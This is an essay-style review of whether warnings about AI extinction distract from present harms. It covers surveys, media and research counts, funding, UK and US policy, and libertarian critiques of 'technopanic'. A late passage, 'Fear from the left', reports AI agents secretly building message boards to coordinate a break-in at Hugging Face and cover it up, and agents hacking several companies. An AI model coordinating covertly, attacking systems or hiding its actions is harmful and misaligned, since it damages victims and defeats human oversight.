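*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a message test from October 2025, meant to find which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 Americans answered fifteen questions, and each question showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk came last. The test did not examine whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms.

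This is useful to anyone planning a campaign, but it doesn't show whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. Because people had to choose between messages, some messages would do better than others even if every one made people more worried about everything. People also tended to pick inequality, the theme closest to what Bender and Gebru write about, as least compelling, so not all the near harms did well. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that AI could cause extinction. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children because public pressure over those could also produce rules against catastrophe. If politicians follow their advice, fear of extinction will lead them to put more present harms on the agenda, though the critics may dislike the motive.

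### What the news covers

If extinction had crowded other dangers out of the news, it would presumably get a lot of coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed English-language articles published in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to identify the negative effects of AI that each article described, then sorted these into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal risks, harmful content and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks came fifth.

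Only environmental damage, the first harm on Bender's list, ranked lower than extinction. This gives her complaint some support, since extinction got more coverage than a harm she considers much more urgent. But the environment might have come last anyway. The study gives totals for the whole period, and testing the claim would require weekly figures showing whether stories about energy use or discrimination became rarer when extinction was in the headlines. Paywalls and dead links also kept most of the articles out of the sample.

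Grunewald did look at change over time, using Google searches. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who worry about extinction, so he was not neutral, but he published his numbers. He estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches about present harms and the people who work on them, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Bender rose by 0.4, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3.

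Grunewald treats copyright as the one possible exception to his conclusion, but his table shows another. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, and the interval around that estimate also excludes zero. The fall is tiny, and searches for the phrase were well above their earlier level after the warnings of spring 2023. The estimates hold only if nothing else affected both sets of searches, which is hard to believe when one news story can mention both subjects. Grunewald also found that prominent AI-ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after those warnings as before. These findings make a collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely, but a modest loss could easily have gone undetected.

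The opposite theory, that worries about AI rise together, also has problems. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the 2023 extinction statement, and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. Extinction warnings had apparently not made the public curious about regulation of any kind, but they also did not stop a present harm from drawing public attention.

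### Where researchers and money go

*Whose Safety?* (2026) is a newer and much larger test that covers research. Silva and co-author Serena Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. Papers on AI safety, which they defined as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. In 2025, safety papers overtook papers on AI ethics, by 1,282 to 1,213. Silva and Oduro describe safety as "overshadowing" ethics.

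The figures don't show that safety research held back ethics research. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, while the conferences tripled in size, so the share of ethics papers rose from about 4.6% to 6.0%. Ethics researchers didn't retreat to their own conferences either, since the proportion of their papers that appeared there fell from 40% to 32%. Ethics research might have grown faster without the competition, and a count of papers can't rule that out.

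It is also unclear how much of the growth in safety research concerns extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, AI scheming, tests of dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an earlier review, also found that safety researchers had a broad range of motives. But fear of catastrophe surely inspired more than 28 of the papers. Over half were about interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or alignment training, and people who fear losing control of AI want research on both.

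Silva and Oduro have better evidence of neglect. They found that only eight safety papers mentioned race in the abstract and none named Black communities, even though researchers elsewhere had found that filters for toxic language, a common safety measure, can harm speakers of African American English. Ignoring a harm does not necessarily take resources away from the people who study it, but the neglect will matter more if safety researchers increasingly decide which tests companies run.

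AI safety and AI ethics seem to draw on different people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of 6,442 papers, found that about 83% of links in the research network stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. This makes it less likely that safety grew by recruiting ethics researchers, though both fields may compete for the same students and grants.

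There is little evidence on whether warnings of extinction drew money away from work on present harms. Grunewald looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics. In 2021 Ford gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave $1.1 million over two years, raising its annual support from about $333,000 to $550,000. Ford also gave more to the Algorithmic Justice League, and that November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. So the warnings did not cause an immediate funding crisis, but a few grants made within months of them can't show what happened later.

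Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, guesses in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. Even raising that much would have taken money from work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work. Some might instead have given to pandemic prevention or another cause unrelated to AI.

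### What governments and companies act on

In October 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of extinction diverts resources and legislation, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Grunewald reasonably counts this against the distraction claim. He counts the British government's AI Safety Summit the following month as slight evidence for the claim, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction and only one with democracy, rights and fairness.

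Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and longtime critic of exaggerated claims about AI, once accepted the distraction argument but has publicly withdrawn it. Responding to Hoes and Gilardi's paper in 2025, he wrote that the argument did not hold for either individual opinion or policy. He said that since the executive order, safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

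Britain's AI Safety Institute looks like better evidence for the critics. When the government founded it in 2023, it focused mainly on weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent AI, and partly on misinformation and bias, Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

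Here an official body did drop a present harm, but national security seems to have replaced it. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), published by Parliament, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, described the institute's concerns as "serious AI risks with security implications" and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. Criminals already use AI for the last two, so the institute was keeping some present harms while dropping others. Kyle did not include losing control of AI among his examples. The AI Now Institute, which is very critical of the industry, read the change as a turn towards defence and national security. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called it a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", though that group campaigned for rules against catastrophic risks and would presumably have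 welcomed a change driven by fear of extinction.

Kyle told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. If so, the critics' complaint applies better to 2023, when ministers who were worried about extreme risks designed an institute that treated bias as a secondary concern. But without those worries there might have been no institute, and so no official team working even partly on bias.

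The companies' own safety rules follow a similar pattern. Silva and Oduro point out that the frameworks in which leading developers say when a model is too dangerous to release mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They name only two companies, NVIDIA and Cohere, whose frameworks cover discrimination. What a framework covers affects which tests a company builds. But companies might not have promised to hold back a discriminatory model even if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, argues that companies tend to work on dangers that the law covers, that affect profits, or that are easy to identify. It gives discrimination and hate speech as examples of risks that get priority because of regulation. If that is right, a law against a present harm would do more to keep companies working on it than an end to talk of extinction would.

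### Damage without distraction

Marcus thinks the warnings have done harm in another way. In an article published two days after Coxon's resignation, he rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030. He expects machines to become superintelligent eventually, but says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how such a machine, if it wanted power, would end up killing every human. He also says that AI is already causing harm, that many of its risks are real, and that Coxon was telling the truth about what people inside the companies believe.

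He complains that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse". He writes that whenever people shout that AI will kill us all, investors put in billions more, and that this has concentrated power in a few companies, which he considers a serious danger in itself.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not address this argument. Even if everyone worried about discrimination as much as before, the harm could still grow because the companies responsible had more money and influence. But Marcus, like Serazio, does not compare what investors did with what they would have done without the warnings.

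## How this differs from the libertarian charge of moral panic

Libertarians have long made Marcus's complaint about other technologies, that frightening talk ends up strengthening a few large companies. They also tend to dismiss warnings of extinction, as Bender and Gebru do. But Bender and Gebru think the industry has oversold a harmful product, whereas libertarians mostly think AI will be powerful and good, and that frightened governments will spoil it.

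### Thierer on technopanics

Adam Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, set out the argument in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). A technopanic is a moral panic about a technology. It depends on "threat inflation", a term Thierer borrowed from foreign-policy research. The term refers to attempts by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". His main examples were child safety online, privacy and cybersecurity.

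Violent video games show how he takes such a fear apart. Campaigners say that the games make children violent, so children should not play them. Thierer replies that researchers dispute the link, that a violent child may have other troubles, that children react differently, and that parents can screen games without a ban. In a panic, lawmakers skip these questions and adopt the precautionary principle, which forbids people to use an invention until its developer proves it harmless. Nobody can prove that, so a strict version of the principle would stop all innovation. A milder version still has a cost, but one that is hard to see, because nobody misses a product that never existed. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, some privacy advocates tried to stop it from scanning emails to choose advertisements. By 2012 about 425 million people were using the service. (Its popularity doesn't show that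 the advocates were wrong about privacy, only that a ban would have cost people something they wanted.)

Thierer prefers trial and error, in which people use a technology, are sometimes hurt, and learn from it, as they do with hammers. But he accepts that some things are too dangerous for this. His example is uranium, which most governments forbid private citizens to own. He would also consider regulation in other cases, given evidence of "clear harm or market failure".

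The uranium exception matters for AI because trial and error works only if we survive the errors, and people who warn of extinction think we might not survive an error with superintelligence. Thierer's principles therefore don't rule out a ban on superintelligence. They leave open whether superintelligence is more like a hammer or more like uranium. Calling the fear "threat inflation" can't settle that question, because someone has to do a disinterested analysis of the threat first.

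Thierer has since applied the idea to AI. With Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, and Taylor Barkley, he wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), which described 2023 and early 2024 as "banner years" for panics about AI. The three quote his 2013 definition of a technopanic but leave out its closing words, "especially by the young". The change is sensible, since fear of superintelligence has little to do with teenagers, but it weakens the comparison with past panics. Those often involved adults alarmed by an unfamiliar pastime, while many of the people alarmed by AI helped to build it.

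Thierer told a House hearing, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, that American developers risked being squeezed between European regulation and a growing number of state laws. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his general rule as letting people experiment unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat", and dealing with abuses through narrow laws. Some opponents of broad rules reach a similar conclusion without accusing anyone of panic. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, accepts that AI is risky, as are electricity and teenage drivers, and asks whether a proposed rule addresses the risk where it arises.

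### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, made a much less cautious version of the case in June 2023, days after the extinction statement. In *Why AI Will Save the World* he wrote that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, and that AI now had a "full-blown" one. He considered fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality or help bad people do bad things. He accepted only the last, and thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. He thought the greatest risk was that China would win the AI race.

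On extinction, Andreessen argued that AI has no goals and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". Seymour makes nearly the same point from the left, using a thermostat as the example. Unlike Seymour, Andreessen also expects AI to give every child an "infinitely patient" tutor and to help cure all diseases. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, objects that Andreessen credits AI with all the human virtues when praising it but treats it as mere code when someone is worried. Andreessen could answer that a tool can be very powerful without wanting anything. But then his reassurance depends on people keeping control of the tool, which is what his opponents doubt.

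Jacobs also asks whether the Pessimists Archive, the collection of old technology scares that Andreessen relies on, includes anyone whose warning came true. The question matters because a collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false. Public-health scientists, for example, correctly warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s.

Andreessen borrows his explanation of who spreads the alarm from the economist Bruce Yandle, whom Thierer also cites. When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competitors. In AI, according to Andreessen, the Baptists sincerely believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept new rivals out. On this account, a warning can be sincere and still serve a company, as Seymour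 says of Coxon and Hubinger. Andreessen also makes his own version of the sales-pitch claim when he suspects that some builders of AI express guilt to boast about how important their work is.

Andreessen also puts "AI ethicist" on a list of professions whose members "are paid to be doomers", so he regards Bender and Gebru as part of the panic. He mocks their sort of worry as "If the murder robots don't get us, the hate speech and misinformation will", and sees efforts to reduce such harms as a route to censorship. Two months earlier, the pro-technology newsletter Pirate Wires (2023) had attacked Gebru and Yudkowsky together as leading figures in "anti-AI zealotry". Its writer thought it absurd for Gebru, of all people, to call the pause letter fearmongering. But it is consistent to think that a product is dangerous because it works badly and that its makers exaggerate how well it works.

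### Hype and panic

Bender, Gebru and those who argue like them speak mostly of "hype" and "fearmongering", and seldom of "moral panic". People who call something a moral panic blame the public, while those who call it hype blame the seller. Barrett (2026) makes a similar case in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*. Barrett describes neighbours at a congresswoman's coffee morning in New Jersey who asked about machines taking over the world, and finds their grim mood "understandable". Barrett instead blames chief executives such as Altman and Amodei, who talk as if they were "passive witnesses" to a danger that someone else should prevent.

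| | Libertarians | AI-ethics critics |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is AI? | Very, and it will improve nearly everything, but it has no will of its own | Much less than its sellers claim, and unreliable |
| Are present harms serious? | Crime is; worry about bias and misinformation is often another panic | Yes, and they deserve most of the attention |
| Who spreads the alarm, and why? | Sincere believers, and executives and experts who profit from rules or grants | Executives who want sales and less liability, and believers in longtermism and related ideas |
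| Whom does the alarm hurt? | Consumers, startups, open-source developers, and countries that fall behind China | People whom AI already harms, and workers the industry exploits |
| What should the law do? | Add few rules and punish people who misuse AI | Make companies disclose more, treat workers fairly and answer for what they build |

Libertarians and AI-ethics critics both say that warnings of extinction distract people from more important problems, but they disagree about which problems those are. Thierer warned in 2013 that panics divert attention from far more serious risks, and Andreessen thinks the panic about AI diverts it from China. The evidence on distraction supports the libertarian version no more than it supports Gebru's.

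Someone can call the fear of extinction from AI a panic without supporting libertarian policies. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* compares the fear to science fiction but still calls for independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems.

Dismissing the danger doesn't make someone a libertarian, either. On 14 September 2026, President Trump said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Marc Hyden reported in R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*. Trump was using the charge politically, without Thierer's reasoning about precaution, and few libertarians would want one powerful man to be the safeguard. But two weeks later he signed voluntary safety standards with AI executives at the White House, and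 in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

### Regulatory capture

Libertarians and AI-ethics critics agree most closely in suspecting regulatory capture, but they are thinking of different ways in which it could happen.

Andreessen is thinking of rules that are expensive to follow. Suppose a licence to sell advanced AI costs $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $20 billion in revenue could easily pay that, but a startup with $10 million could not. The rule would protect the big company from competition even if it made the product no safer. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that a social media company as large as Facebook had the resources to follow more rules and that a smaller one might struggle. Nick Gillespie quotes the remark in Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI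 regulation is here!* (2026).

Gebru is thinking of standards that companies write for themselves. Democracy Now! ran her complaint about "self-policing" on 1 October, two days after the White House signing. A company that causes harm could point to the standard it followed, and a government that might otherwise have passed a law could say the industry was already dealing with the problem.

Andreessen and Gebru would disagree about almost any proposal, because he fears that companies will face too many rules and she fears that the rules will have no force. Hyden says companies "can and should feel free to self-regulate", which Gebru calls capture. Andreessen and Gebru both appeal to existing law, but he wants to prosecute the criminal who uses an AI system, while she wants to hold the company that built it responsible.

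Events in Washington fit Gebru's version better, since what the executives signed was voluntary. But a voluntary standard doesn't take away anyone's right to sue unless lawmakers or courts treat it as a substitute for liability. Andreessen's version fits poorly with two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose requirements depend on a company having at least $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold should spare small rivals, though according to Lawfare, startups dispute this.

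Both versions also have to explain why companies lobby against safety laws. In May 2023 OpenAI's Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, which looked like what Andreessen's bootlegger would do. The next year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and allowed the state to sue if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Andreessen's firm also campaigned against the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

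The California case is hard to reconcile with the idea that big AI companies want regulation to crush their rivals. It fits Gebru's view better, because a company that wants weak standards would naturally oppose a law that lets the state sue it. But it also fits the ordinary explanation that companies support rules they like and oppose rules they don't. Technology companies were also putting $200 million into the 2026 midterm elections to keep Congress "hands off", according to PJ Media's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Pause* (2025). That is a partisan opinion column, so the California case is much better evidence.

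### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 3 September 2026 Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, unveiled a bill on 23 September. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, as Cappelletti (2026)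 reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls the "corporate death penalty". The summary compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, so in Thierer's terms, Sanders and Casar are treating superintelligence like uranium.

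Free-market writers attacked the bill directly. Hyden called it "industry-killing" and said it would damage the economy, medicine and the armed forces while China carried on. He also linked to a post from the libertarian Cato Institute whose title likens the proposal to "hysteria". Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, traced calls for a permanent ban to dislike of the risk and disruption of market capitalism. Andreessen had objected on more practical grounds in 2023, arguing that a ban could not work because AI, unlike plutonium, is only "math and code". This is a serious problem for any ban on models that people can already download, but less of one for a ban on new frontier models, because training them takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

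Libertarians would probably also object that federal approval is the kind of licence that protects large companies. This is an inference from Andreessen's essay, and the objection has limited force, because a company seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to choose a bill that bans what it is trying to build.

The AI-ethics critics had attacked Sanders's reasons six days before the text came out. Bender and colleagues mocked "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" for talking about an AI apocalypse, referring to Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. They also recommended their podcast episode "Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole", about a panel Sanders had hosted with Tegmark.

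These critics' view of the bill has to be inferred. They would probably say that it bans something imaginary and borrows its language from the people selling it. "Superintelligence" began as a philosopher's warning, but technology companies have since turned it into "a marketing buzzword", as Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* notes. They might also complain that the new department would look for systems that resist being shut down or launch cyberattacks, which would not help someone rejected for a job by a biased system. But they have always wanted governments to restrain these companies, and requiring approval before deployment would do that. The ban might even reduce hype, since a company could not boast of having built a superintelligence without admitting to a crime.

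### Fear from the left

Others on the left besides Sanders take the danger seriously. On 14 September The Nation published Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, whose subtitle tells readers to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". Futrelle's argument relies on the summer's break-ins by AI agents. An outside investigation found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through message boards they had secretly built. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

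Cotra's figure is an impression, and Futrelle accepts that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. Still, the break-ins count against Andreessen's assurance that people control AI as they do any other technology. They count less against the AI-ethics critics, who can say that careless companies let them happen. But it is hard to compare 1,200 agents that organised an attack and its cover-up to Magic 8 Balls.

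Opinion is divided on both the right and the left. The PJ Media columnist thinks nobody needs to worry about "Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, but wants guardrails against people who misuse AI and against "overzealous tech lords". Bannon, to judge by Bender's complaint, worries about the apocalypse. On the left, Futrelle wrote in The Nation about Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face, and Seymour wrote about them in Jacobin two days later. Neither trusts the companies, but Futrelle concluded that the warnings were true, while Seymour concluded that they were a sales pitch.
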